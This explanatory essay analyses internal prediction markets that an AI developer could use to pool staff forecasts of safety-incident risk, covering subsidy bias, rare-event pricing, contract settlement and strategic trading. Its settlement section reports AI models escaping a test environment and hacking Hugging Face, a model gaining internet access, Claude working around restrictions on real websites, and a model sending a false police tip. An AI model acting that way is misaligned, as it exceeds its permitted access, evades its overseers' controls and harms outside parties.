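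Computing exact prices in a single combined market becomes impractical when there are many questions, so large markets need a different design. Forty yes-or-no questions have more than a trillion combinations of answers. Ten have only 1,024, so an AI developer with a short list of safety questions could use Hanson's version unchanged.

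## What does the pooled number mean, and how does the subsidy change it?

Suppose 16 of the developer's 30 staff put the risk of an incident at 1%, and the other 14 put it at 20%. The market opens at 1%. Even with a subsidy so small that the opening price has little effect, the pooled number could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, depending on how the staff trade.

| How the staff trade | What the price shows | Price |
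|---|---|---|
| Each moves the price to their own belief | The last trader's belief | 1% or 20% |
| Each treats the price as a summary of earlier traders' evidence | The average of everyone's evidence and the opening price | 9.6% |
| Each has a fixed belief and the same risk tolerance | The average of their log odds | 4.3% |
| Each has a fixed belief and an equal budget, and grows more cautious as it runs down | The average of their probabilities | 9.9% |
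| Each is risk-neutral with a limited budget | The median belief, under some conditions | 1% |

A board that saw 4.3% might assume that most of its staff believed something close to that, when none of them do.

### Two cases where the subsidy does not affect the answer

If employees are risk-neutral, ignore the price and have enough money, each moves the price to their own belief. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* that the price in such a market may never settle. It would jump between 1% and 20% for as long as the two camps kept trading. A larger b would put more money at stake without changing those two prices. With b at $10,000, an employee who moved the price from 20% to 1% would need to be able to cover a loss of $29,957, so few people could trade like this for long.

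The subsidy also has no effect on the price in Abernethy and colleagues' model where traders know how many people traded before them and average their samples with the opening price. The opening price is the sponsor's opinion, and it has the same weight as one employee's sample. The first trader moves the price halfway to their own sample, the second moves it a third of the way, and the thirtieth moves it one thirty-first of the way. If the price opened at 1% and every sample were 5%, the first trader would move it to 3%, the second to 3.7%, and the thirtieth to 4.9%.

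Employees who miscount how many colleagues have already traded will move the price by the wrong amount. Suppose an employee's sample points to 10%, and the price is 5% after 24 colleagues have traded. The employee should move the price to 5.2%, but would move it to 5.8% if they thought only four had traded.

Which model fits depends partly on why staff disagree. Yu and colleagues divide earlier research into two streams. In one, people start from the same view but see different evidence, and trading brings them to a common belief. In the other, people have the same evidence but read it differently, and the price settles at some kind of average of their beliefs. Sethi and Vaughan (2015), in *Belief Aggregation with Automated Market Makers*, work in the second stream and suggest treating each person's belief as the output of a different analytical model, since a forecast from an average of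 models may be better than one from any single model. An AI developer's staff probably disagree for both reasons, because they have seen different tests and also differ about what a given test shows.

### The opening price as one more participant

When traders hold fixed beliefs and dislike risk, the subsidy changes the number. In *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, Pennock and Wellman (2013) work out how many shares such a trader wants. They assume constant risk aversion, so the size of a trader's bet does not depend on their wealth.

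Risk tolerance is then a dollar amount, t. If an employee stands to be t dollars better off with an incident than without one, an extra dollar in the incident outcome is worth only 37% as much to them as it was before they bet. That has the same effect on their trading as lowering their log odds of an incident by 1. They stop buying when their belief, discounted in this way, equals the price. If ℓ is the log odds of their belief and L is the log odds of the price, they want to hold this many incident shares:

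t(ℓ − L)

An employee with a tolerance of $200 who believes the probability is 5% and sees a price of 1.8% wants 206 shares, which is 200 times the 1.03 difference in log odds between the two.

Staff can only buy these shares from the market maker, which has sold b times the change in log odds since the opening price, L₀. The two totals must match:

b(L − L₀) = Σ tᵢ(ℓᵢ − L)

Solving for L gives the price at which nobody wants to trade any more:

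L = (b·L₀ + Σ tᵢℓᵢ) / (b + Σ tᵢ)

Abernethy and colleagues derived this result for a fixed b, and Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017) let b vary in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*. Yu and colleagues prove that the order of trading does not affect the result, as long as everyone can keep returning to trade. The market maker counts as one more participant, with the opening price as its belief and b as its risk tolerance.

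Suppose that all 30 staff believe the risk is 5%, and each has a risk tolerance of $200, for a combined tolerance of $6,000. The market opens at 1%.

| b | Weight of the opening price | Price settles at | Shares each employee holds | Average expected profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 14% | 4.0% | 47 | $1.34 |
| $10,000 | 63% | 1.8% | 206 | $7.47 |
| $100,000 | 94% | 1.1% | 311 | $12.31 |

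The staff's beliefs are the same in every row. With the largest subsidy, a board would see a number close to the developer's opening guess and might conclude that staff agreed with it, even though they all think the risk is five times as high.

The extra subsidy also adds little to the staff's expected profit. Raising b a hundredfold raises an employee's expected profit only about ninefold, because people with a risk tolerance of $200 do not want many more shares even when the price barely rises. With b at $100,000, these 30 people together can expect $369, while a single risk-neutral employee could expect $4,129 from correcting the price.

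The $200 figure is invented, and the result depends on how b compares with the total tolerance. If each employee had a tolerance of $2,000, the market with b at $10,000 would settle at 4.0%. No developer knows its staff's total tolerance in advance. In a doctoral thesis on forecasting markets, Hassoun models how the price responds to trades using a single parameter that combines the market's design with traders' risk tolerance. He estimates how this parameter varies between markets and over time. A developer could not safely assume that its staff's tolerance, once measured, would stay the same.

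### Whose belief counts for more

The formula weights each person's belief by their risk tolerance. Pennock and Wellman derive the same average for people trading without a market maker, and compare these weights to the "expert weights" statisticians use to combine opinions. They read a high tolerance as a sign of confidence, since a confident person will stake more.

In a company, a high risk tolerance could just as well reflect wealth. An executive with a tolerance of $5,800 would have as much influence as 29 engineers with $200 each, even if one of those engineers ran the containment tests. If senior employees are also more worried, as Samuel Marks said Anthropic's are, the pooled number would move towards their view because they can afford larger bets.

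Individual trades are also hard to interpret. If each of the 30 staff who believe 5% traded once, with b at $10,000, the price would reach 2.1%, above the 1.8% at which it eventually settles. Those who bought early, at prices near 1%, would then hold more shares than they want at 2.1%, and would sell some when they returned. Abernethy and colleagues show that someone who already owns incident shares trades like someone who owns none and has a lower estimate. Sethi and Vaughan give an example in which a trader sells even though the price is still below the trader's own estimate. A board watching the trades could mistake such sales for a sign that staff now think an incident is less likely.

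If the board knew the staff's total tolerance, it could undo the effect of the subsidy. The staff's average log odds are:

L + (b / Σ tᵢ)(L − L₀)

With b at $10,000 and a total tolerance of $6,000, a price of 1.84% converts back to 5%. If the board mistakenly used $12,000 as the total tolerance, it would get 3.0%, and if it used $3,000, it would get 12.9%. With b at $1,000, the same two mistakes would give 4.5% and 6.2%. A large subsidy therefore makes the price more misleading and harder to correct.

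### Traders who can run out of money

People with a small budget usually grow more cautious as they spend it, although assuming constant risk aversion simplifies the algebra. Sethi and Vaughan simulate such increasingly cautious traders, who return to the market until nobody wants to trade. The price settles close to a weighted average of probabilities rather than log odds. Each trader's belief is weighted by their budget, and the opening price is weighted by the most the sponsor can lose.

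In 100 simulated markets with five traders each, this formula's estimate differed from the final price by 0.9 percentage points on average. Leaving out the opening price raised the average error to 2.3 points. An error of 0.9 points hardly matters in the simulated markets, which opened at 50%, but in the developer's market it would be almost as large as the opening price.

The formula has another problem when the opening price is 1%. If the 30 staff who believe 5% each have a budget of $200 and b is $10,000, the formula predicts a price of 1.5%, because the sponsor's maximum loss of $46,052 is much larger than the staff's combined $6,000. An exact solution, using the logarithmic utility that Sethi and Vaughan tested most closely, gives 2.2%. A low opening price increases the sponsor's maximum loss but not the number of shares needed to move the log odds by a given amount, so the maximum loss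 overstates how much the sponsor's opinion lowers the price.

Sethi and Vaughan recommend using the formula in reverse to estimate the traders' average belief, and say that this is always better than using the price itself as the estimate. It would be worse for the developer, because the formula would turn a price of 2.2% into a staff belief of 11%, which is further from 5% than the price is.

Their point about play money is more useful here. A company that issues its own currency can give everyone the same budget, so that an executive has no more influence than a test engineer. It can also let budgets carry over from one question to the next, which gives successful forecasters more weight. Finding those forecasters through questions about rare incidents would be slow, because someone who correctly puts the annual risk at 5% and buys at 1% loses the bet in 19 years out of 20.

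Risk-neutral people with fixed budgets spend everything on one side of a bet. Sethi and Vaughan cite the economist Charles Manski's result that when such people trade with one another at a single price, the price is a quantile of their beliefs, which can be far from the average. Suppose 29 employees think an incident is almost impossible, one thinks it fairly likely, and each stakes $200. The price will be 3.3%, because at that price the worried employee can buy 6,000 incident shares, which is as many as the other 29 can afford to sell.

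According to Yu and colleagues, *On a participation structure that ensures representative prices in prediction markets* (Carvalho, 2017) shows that the price in a yes-or-no logarithmic market converges to the median belief when traders are risk-neutral and have limited budgets. For the staff split between 1% and 20%, the median is 1%. It would still be 1% if the 14 worried employees raised their estimates to 90%, which is a drawback in a warning system.

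The developer's market might not reach the median anyway. Suppose b is $10,000 and each employee has $50. The 14 worried employees could together raise the price from 1% to 7.7%. The 16 sceptics, who believe the probability is 1%, could then bring the price down only to 7.1% before their money ran out, because betting against a rare incident ties up much more cash than betting on it.

*Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* shows that, under the logarithmic rule and for suitable sets of contracts, splitting a budget between two traders with the same belief does not change how far they move prices. The order in which people trade can matter, though. Yu and colleagues give an example with two traders whose caution depends on their wealth, where swapping the order changes one settled price from 44% to 48%. They prove that such differences fade as the number of traders grows, provided that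 people arrive at random and their beliefs and wealth are independent.

### A small subsidy has its own cost

Dudík and colleagues divide the error in a market's forecast into three parts. Sampling error is the gap between the truth and the price traders would settle on among themselves. Market-maker bias is the gap between that price and the one they settle on when they trade with the market maker. Convergence error is the gap between the settled price with the market maker and the price when someone reads it.

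Suppose the true risk is 7%, all the staff believe it is 5%, their market will settle at 1.8%, and the board checks the price when it has reached only 1.5%. The sampling error is then 2 percentage points, the market-maker bias is 3.2 and the convergence error is 0.3. The developer's choice of b affects the market-maker bias and the convergence error, but it cannot correct what the staff believe.

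Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is proportional to b when b is small. In the developer's market, b is too large for this to be a good approximation. A tenfold increase, from $1,000 to $10,000, raises the bias only about fourfold, from 0.24 to 1.03 in log odds. The bias can never exceed 1.65, the distance from the staff's belief to the opening price.

A very small b removes most of the bias but makes the price move more with each trade. Suppose the market has settled and a new employee arrives who has a tolerance of $200 and believes the probability is 20%. With b at $1,000, the newcomer raises the price from 4.0% to 5.3%, and it falls back to 4.2% as colleagues respond. With b at $10,000, the price rises from 1.84% to 1.94% and settles at 1.90%. A board that checked the first market just after the newcomer traded would see a price more than a percentage point above where it settles.

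When b is much smaller than one person's tolerance, each trader almost completely undoes the previous trader's move. By Dudík and colleagues' formula, each trade closes only a small fraction of the remaining gap, roughly b divided by the total tolerance. With b at $10, staff who disagreed would need about 400 trades, or 14 each, to halve the gap. Few employees would trade that often on a single safety question.

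Dudík and colleagues tested the trade-off by simulating ten traders with equal risk tolerance and five possible outcomes. The true probabilities were 92% for one outcome and 2% for each of the others, and each trader had a very noisy estimate of them. In every round, a randomly chosen trader made the trade they most wanted. The researchers averaged the combined bias and convergence error over 20 random sequences of trades. Markets with a larger b had smaller errors after a few trades, but markets with a smaller b did better as trading went on. *Optimizing the liquidity parameter of logarithmic market scoring rules prediction markets* (2018) similarly finds that, for any number of traders, prices converge fastest at one value of b.

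The simulation's four unlikely outcomes resemble the developer's incident, but its traders kept trading throughout. A dozen engineers who each trade twice a year would be at the early stage, where a larger b helps convergence. They would also have little money at stake, which worsens the bias from a larger b.

Dudík and colleagues advise setting b in proportion to the money that traders are willing to spend. If 30 more people with the same tolerance joined the market, the developer could double b without adding to the bias. This rule does not determine how much bias is acceptable. If the board wanted staff beliefs to have 90% of the weight, the developer would have to keep b at or below about $670. The whole correction from 1% to 5% would be worth only $28, even to a risk-neutral trader. The developer therefore cannot pay much for information through this market without its own opinion affecting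 the pooled number.

### When staff learn from a diluted price

The log-odds formula assumes that staff do not learn from the price. Pennock and Wellman observe that their similar result can also describe people's beliefs after they have learned from the price. The algebra still holds under that reading, but those beliefs depend partly on the price, which in a subsidized market depends partly on b.

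Suppose each employee whose own evidence points to 5% instead adopts the average, in log odds, of 5% and the market price. They then want half as many shares at any given price, as if their tolerance had fallen from $200 to $100. With b at $10,000, the market settles at 1.5% instead of 1.8%. Much of the price comes from the developer's opening guess, although staff think they are deferring to their colleagues. The developer could reduce this effect by telling staff how much weight it thinks its opening price has.

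Staff who understood the market perfectly would avoid this mistake by recognizing that 1.8% was a diluted figure and working out what their colleagues must believe. Sethi and Vaughan cite research showing that, under some conditions, even risk-averse traders who start from the same view end up with a price that reflects all their evidence. If the developer's staff could do this, b would have no lasting effect on the number, but that seems a lot to expect from people who fit trading in between meetings.

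Like any average, the log-odds formula also does not add up unrelated evidence. If five employees each know of a different failed test that multiplies the odds of an incident by five, the market settles no higher than 4.8%, while anyone who knew of all five tests would put the risk at 97%.

### Evidence that colleagues share

More traders reduce sampling error only if their mistakes are at least partly independent. Dudík and colleagues assume that each trader's belief is an independent, noisy estimate of the truth, and show that the error then shrinks with the square root of the number of traders. They don't analyze biased or correlated beliefs.

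People at one company are likely to make correlated mistakes. They read the same test reports, use the same monitoring tools and may all have heard the same talk by the head of safety. If a bug in the test software hides a dangerous behaviour, everyone who relies on the results will underestimate the risk, and adding more traders who rely on them won't correct the error.

The standard formula for the variance of an average shows how quickly correlated errors limit the value of adding people. Suppose the true risk is 5%, and each employee's estimate has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1 in log odds. If 30 employees' errors are independent, the typical error of their average is 0.18, and about two-thirds of the time the average will be between 4.2% and 5.9%. If the correlation between any two employees' errors is 0.5, the typical error is 0.72 and the range is 2.5% to 9.7%. The average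 of all 30 is then slightly less accurate than the average of two people with independent errors, and adding more colleagues could never make it more accurate than that.

Unequal influence makes the pooled number less reliable. Dudík and colleagues measure this effect with an effective sample size, the square of the total risk tolerance divided by the sum of the squared tolerances. Thirty people with equal tolerance have an effective sample size of 30. If one executive has a tolerance of $5,800 and 29 colleagues have $200 each, the effective sample size is below four, even if their mistakes are independent.

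Neither the price nor b shows how much the staff's evidence overlaps. The developer would learn more by recruiting a few traders who rely on different evidence, such as an outside tester with separate tools, than by inviting another hundred employees who read the same dashboard.

### What to show beside the price

The board should see b and the opening price whenever it sees the pooled number. "1.8%, opened at 1%, b = $10,000" lets it notice that the sponsor's opinion may account for much of the answer. The board also needs the name of the rule, because Karimi and Dimitrov note in *Risk Bias in Market Scoring Rules* that this kind of liquidity measure can only compare market makers from the same family. A b of $10,000 would mean something different under the quadratic rule.

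The board also needs to know how many people took part, including employees who looked at the price, agreed with it and did not trade. They don't appear in the trading record, but they would have traded if the price had moved away from their belief, so they help keep the price where it is. The price could be the same whether all 30 employees considered the question or only three engineers did and the other 27 people never opened the page, but the board should trust it more in the first case.

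Finally, the board should know how many traders had spent their whole budget, and whether they were buying or selling. If the 14 worried employees have each spent their $50 and the price is 7.1%, the board can infer that they believe the risk is higher than that, but not how much higher. If they stopped buying with money left, 7.1% is better evidence of what they believe.

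## Can such a market price rare and catastrophic events?

An engineer who correctly puts the annual risk at 3% and moves the price there from 1% loses $204 in 97 years out of 100. Someone who made this trade every year would have a 74% chance of losing ten times in a row, and would need 23 years for an even chance of winning at least once. The average profit is only $132 a year.

Mistakes also cost traders little. If the right probability is 1%, an engineer who keeps pushing the price to 3% loses an average of $92 a year, which is unlikely to change a firmly held opinion. An online essay, *Futarchy xrisks and near misses*, describes this weak penalty for error as the main problem with markets on existential risks, because people are so irrational about such risks.

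### Small rewards, paid late

Bettors tend to overpay for longshots, which economists call the favourite-longshot bias. *Explaining the Favorite–Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) found that bets on American racehorses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, while bets on favourites lost about 5.5%. At exactly 100 to 1, a 61% loss means that the horse wins about one race in 260. Racing produces enough results to measure this bias, but nobody has a comparable record for AI incidents, so the racing data are only a reason to be wary of prices near 1%.

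A company market could overprice rare events even if none of its staff enjoyed gambling. The product manager who lowered the price from 5% to 2% had to deposit $9,163 and would make $311 if the year passed without an incident. At 4% interest, the same money would have earned $367 in a bank. Even a manager who was certain that nothing would happen should stop selling at about 3.8%, because below that price the bank pays more. The engineer who raised the price gave up only $8 in interest. The wait for a payout therefore does little to discourage people from raising a low price, but it can stop anyone from lowering it again.

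Shabashev describes the same effect on a more likely event. He roughly calculates that someone who is 80% sure of an election result four years away should pay less than 64 cents for a $1 contract, because the money could have earned interest elsewhere. Compounding at 4% a year gives 68 cents. In mid-2025 Polymarket began paying 4% a year on some long-dated positions for this reason. An AI developer could pay interest too, or use play money, which earns no interest elsewhere.

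Asking about many rare events would help more than interest, which does not make the reward larger or more frequent. An engineer who made the same trade on 20 unrelated contracts would have a 46% chance of at least one payout and an average profit of about $2,600. The developer would need to be able to cover a loss of $921,000, though it would expect to pay far less. It could also pay staff a flat fee for taking part, but they would get it whether or not they had read anything.

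### Payment in a damaged world

Suppose a dollar would be worth only a tenth as much to the engineer after an incident, because there would be little to buy or the payment might never arrive. An engineer who put the risk at 3% would trade as if it were 0.3%, and would sell at 1%. If a dollar kept half its value, the engineer would trade as if the risk were 1.5%. In both cases the price would understate the engineer's estimate.

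A contract on human extinction is the extreme case. According to *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, everyone could buy "No" for a guaranteed profit, since no one would survive to take the loss if extinction happened. In the developer's market that profit would be tiny. Pushing the price from 1% to 0.1% would earn $90 on a deposit of $23,026, or 0.4% a year. If the developer paid no interest on deposits, nobody would have a reason to trade, and the price would stay wherever the developer had set it. If the developer did pay interest, the price would fall towards zero whatever staff believed.

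Hanson proposed trading something that people would still want as disaster approached. In a blog post, *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a shelter in a mine with years of food and power and about 80 residents, 30 of them amateurs. A refuge ticket gives its holder one of the amateur places for a set period. To use it, the holder reports to a matching holiday resort, which has its own tickets. The sponsor auctions both kinds years ahead and subsidizes trading in them. Some tickets would be valid only if a certain event had just happened, such as the United States and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. The price of such a resort ticket would reflect the chance of the event, and the price of the refuge ticket would also reflect the chance that a disaster would follow in which the refuge helped people survive.

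In a second post, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson lists other things that would move the price of a refuge ticket, including interest rates, general wealth, the supply of places, and the risk that the holder arrives too late or that the administrators refuse entry. A market maker that swapped refuge tickets for resort tickets would roughly cancel out interest rates, wealth and local growth, because they affect both prices.

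Even then, the price would depend on both the chance of a disaster and the value of a place in the refuge. A $500 price difference between a refuge ticket and its resort ticket would imply a 0.5% risk if people valued a place during a disaster at $100,000, but a 0.05% risk if they valued it at $1 million. *Bets on an Extreme Future* adds that the tickets only cover futures in which shelters work, the holder has time to reach one, and people still honour tickets. The price would therefore not reflect the risk of an AI disaster that was sudden or that no shelter could withstand.

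The developer can avoid these problems by asking about a smaller incident, one that is severe but that most people would survive. Banks would still be open afterward, and the dollar would be worth about the same. Pietruska's *Catastrophe markets* describes how people already use Kalshi and Polymarket to bet on major hurricanes and earthquakes. The developer might not survive an incident it caused, so it should place the $46,052 with an outside party before the market opens.

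### Who decides whether the incident happened?

A market on a survivable catastrophe could take its wording from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

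The developer could build its contract from the numbers and the three routes, but it should leave out "foreseeable". Otherwise, a disaster that nobody had foreseen might not count as an incident. A judge will still have to decide whether a model did "contribute materially". If a criminal gang uses a model for part of an attack, people could argue for years about how much the model contributed.

The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The theft of a model's weights counts only if someone is hurt. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if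 this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Traders cannot see these reports, which would otherwise be a convenient basis for settling the contract. The reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts them from public records requests and requires the state to publish only anonymized totals. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the total were one, traders would not know which developer had reported the incident, though a total of zero would suggest that none had.

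A contract's wording can determine whether it pays out on an incident. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in that law, SB 53. The hack was reportable under the European Union's AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). OpenAI later asked California to cover models still in training, and to count conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, as reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A contract using OpenAI's proposed wording would probably have paid out on the hack, while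 one modelled on SB 53 would not.

California may still change its rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November, argues that the state still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A 12-month contract should therefore include its full definition of an incident instead of referring to "the law".

An employer that settles the contract itself has a conflict of interest, which comes more from legal risk than from the cost of the bets. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". A company facing such a lawsuit would not want an internal document declaring a catastrophic incident.

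The price will partly reflect how traders expect the judge to rule. If they think the judge would recognize only 70% of real incidents, a risk they put at 3% will trade at 2.1%. False alarms matter more when the event is rare. If the same judge also declared an incident in 1 of every 100 years without one, a real risk of 1% would trade at 1.7%.

The developer can reduce these problems by naming an outside judge before trading starts, perhaps an assessor such as METR that already sees private data. The developer could also ask the judge to rule on last year's incidents as a trial and show staff the rulings, so that traders know before they buy whether the judge would count, for example, the Hugging Face hack.

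### From lesser incidents to greater ones

Lesser incidents are common enough for questions about them to settle within a year. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers incidents at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in about two months. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

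A contract on such actions would need a settlement date some months after the period it covered, because incidents can be discovered late. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site in July, and that the police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. If the contract year had ended on 31 July and the judge had ruled the next day, the judge would have missed the tip.

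A pause in training is easier to date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. A contract on such a pause would have paid out if it required at least one week, but not if it required two. However, the company decides when to pause, so a high price could mean that staff expect dangerous model behaviour, cautious managers, or both.

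The developer could link lesser incidents to the catastrophe through conditional questions, which cancel all bets if their condition is not met. Suppose staff put these probabilities on three questions:

| Question | Probability | How often the bets stand |
|---|---|---|
| Will a model act on an outside system without permission this year? | 40% | Every year |
| If so, will it injure someone or do at least $1 million of damage? | 5% | 4 years in 10 |
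| If so, will the harm reach the size in SB 53? | 2% | 1 year in 50 |

Multiplying the three gives a 0.04% annual risk of a catastrophe by this route. The board can see from the chain which step staff are relying on for safety, and outcomes on the first question would soon show whether they judge that step well. The last question would almost never be tested. If its true answer were 10%, the annual risk would be 0.2%, five times as high, and decades of good forecasts on the first question would not reveal the mistake.

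The chain also leaves out any catastrophe that happens without a smaller incident first. Staff must also forecast how the developer would react to a warning. For example, after its research model gained internet access, OpenAI moved its most advanced training to systems with no live internet connection, which may have made a later catastrophe less likely.

Records of other disasters suggest another way to estimate the frequency of large incidents from that of small ones. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, notes that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size divides the frequency by the same factor. Suppose AI incidents costing at least $1 million happen once every three years. If the factor is 10, incidents costing at least $1 billion have an annual chance of about 0.03%. If it is about 3.2,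 the chance is about 1%. A few years of data on small incidents could not show which factor is right, or whether AI incidents follow a power law at all.

### Scoring staff against a later colleague

Some safety questions have no outcome that anyone can check. For example, nobody may ever find out whether a model had hidden goals that it never acted on. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on what people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and should know more.

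Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, turn a similar idea into a market scoring rule. Staff trade once each, in sequence, and can see all the earlier reports. After each report the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final trader's probability then takes the place of the outcome. If the final trader reports r, someone who moved the price from q to s receives:

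b[r ln(s/q) + (1−r) ln((1−s)/(1−q))]

This is the ordinary logarithmic payment averaged over the two outcomes, with the final trader's probabilities as weights. In a market that sells shares, each incident share pays r dollars at the close instead of $1 or nothing. The engineer who bought 11,190 shares for $204 would receive:

| Final report | Payment per share | Engineer's profit |
|---|---|---|
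| 1% | 1 cent | −$92 |
| 3% | 3 cents | $132 |
| 10% | 10 cents | $915 |

An engineer who expects the final report to average 3% still expects to make $132, but is paid as soon as the market closes, before any disaster. The sponsor's loss is still bounded, as long as everyone is scored against the same final trader's report.

Staff may try to influence the final trader, who scores them. The rule pays more when two people agree on a confident forecast than when they agree on an uncertain one, so an engineer may gain by exaggerating if the final trader will believe it. If the engineer's report is hidden from the final trader, the engineer does better by moving it towards what someone without the engineer's evidence would think.

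Srinivasan and colleagues prove that traders do best by reporting honestly when the final trader has enough extra evidence to outweigh any one person's influence. The last few traders have too few colleagues after them for this to hold, so they receive a flat fee instead of a score. The proof assumes that all traders are rational and risk-neutral, know that the others are too, and start from the same view. Different pieces of evidence must lead to different probabilities. Each trader's evidence must be independent of everyone else's once the true answer is fixed. It must also be informative to some minimum degree without being conclusive.

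The proof requires far more later traders when their evidence is weak. If everyone's evidence were like the containment test, which fails in 10% of years with an incident and 2% of years without one, the formula would require 614 later traders to guarantee honesty. If each person had an independent test that failed in 80% of incident years and 20% of others, six would be enough. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and a related result limits how much anyone could gain by lying when the sponsor cannot work out the exact number. Even so, a company with 30 staff and weak evidence has far fewer traders than the guarantee requires.

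The developer could instead appoint trusted people, such as outside assessors, as the last few traders. That might also help with the independence condition, since colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. If the final trader shares a mistake, the market will reward everyone who agreed with it. In an ordinary market, those traders would eventually lose money on the mistake if an incident happened.

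Staff could also reach another stable result besides honesty, in which they all leave the price at 1% and nobody makes or loses anything. Honest trading pays better on average, but busy people may accept earning nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their design on real traders, and call such tests the most important next step.

### Telling 1% from 3%

Suppose the developer runs many contracts that all open at 1%, and staff move every one to 3%. The board wants to know whether the staff or the opening prices were right. Each incident triples the odds that the staff were right, because it was three times as likely under their estimate. Each contract that ends without an incident multiplies those odds by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. Ten such contracts would lower the odds by less than a fifth.

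If 3% is right, each contract adds an average of 0.0132, the relative entropy between the two numbers, to the log odds in favour of the staff. A board that began undecided would need about 228 contracts to reach odds of 20 to 1, or log odds of 3.0. If 1% is right, it would need about 325 contracts to reach 20 to 1 in favour of the opening prices.

A conventional statistical test leads to a similar result. With 262 contracts, the board could side with the staff if six or more paid out. It would then have a 5% chance of siding with them wrongly if the true risk was 1%, and an 80% chance of siding with them if the true risk was 3%. At ten contracts a year, 262 contracts would take 26 years. The test would take longer if the contracts were related, and at one company they probably would be, because a single failure could trigger several at once.

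The odds method would need only about 20 contracts to distinguish a true probability of 10% from one of 30%. The board could therefore check within a few years how well staff forecast lesser incidents, but a good record on those would not prove that staff can tell 1% from 3%.

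## Do staff who can trade repeatedly reveal what they know?

An employee who will trade only once does best by moving the price to their true belief, but the developer's staff can trade repeatedly all year. A returning trader's profit also depends on what colleagues do in between, because their trades set the price at which the returning trader's next trade starts. Even someone with no stake outside the market can therefore profit by holding back what they know, or by misleading colleagues and then correcting their mistakes.

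### Two people with half the answer each

Suppose an incident will happen only if the test environment has a hole and the model would use it. Each has a 10% chance and the two are independent, so the risk is 1%, which is also the market's opening price. A containment engineer finds out whether there is a hole, and an analyst finds out whether the model would use one. The engineer trades, then the analyst, then the engineer again.

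An engineer who finds a hole puts the risk at 10%. They can raise the price to 10% at once, or leave it at 1% until the analyst has traded. With b at $10,000, their average profits are:

| Engineer's plan | Engineer | Analyst | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade at once | $1,445 | $3,251 | $4,696 |
| Wait for the analyst | $2,303 | $2,393 | $4,696 |

The total is fixed because the last trade brings the price to the truth either way, so the engineer can gain only at the analyst's expense. An engineer who trades at once reveals the information the analyst lacks, and the analyst then profits by moving the price the rest of the way. An engineer who finds no hole also gains by waiting, though only about $5. Both kinds of engineer therefore wait, and the analyst learns nothing from the unmoved price. A board that checked the market in the meantime would see 1%, although one of its engineers might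 know that the risk was 10%.

Bluffing can pay even more, if colleagues believe it. An engineer who finds no hole knows that there will be no incident, and can earn $100 by pushing the price towards zero. If they instead raise it to 10%, that trade is sure to lose $953. But one time in ten, the analyst knows that the model would use a hole, wrongly concludes from the price that there is one, and raises the price to 99%. The engineer then sells until the price is back at 1%, making $45,951 on those sales. The bluff's average profit is $3,642, though the engineer would have to deposit about $23,000 to make the trades.

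An analyst who could lose that much would be suspicious. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, solve a version of this game with two coin flips, in which the first player must either trade honestly or pretend to have seen heads. With the developer's numbers, an engineer who found no hole would pretend to have found one about 6% of the time. An analyst who knew that the model would use any hole would therefore raise a price of 10% to 65%, not 100%. The engineer's second trade would still correct the price, but until then the board would see 65% when the truth was either 0% or 100%.

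### When it pays to speak first

Whether traders profit most by being honest depends on how their evidence is related. Suppose two engineers run separate tests of one model, each with the same failure rates as the earlier containment test (10% in years with an incident, 2% in years without). Their results are conditionally independent, which means that if we already knew whether there would be an incident, knowing one result wouldn't help us predict the other. Chen and colleagues prove that when evidence is conditionally independent, trading honestly at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium of a market with a finite number of trades. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing their own plan while the others keep to theirs.

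The two tests' results partly overlap. A failure in the first raises the chance that the second will fail from 2.1% to 2.4%, so a colleague who trades first is likely to take a little of the profit. An engineer whose test has failed expects to make $382 by trading at once and $379 by waiting for the other engineer to trade. Trading as if the test had passed, then correcting the price later, would also cost the engineer about $2.

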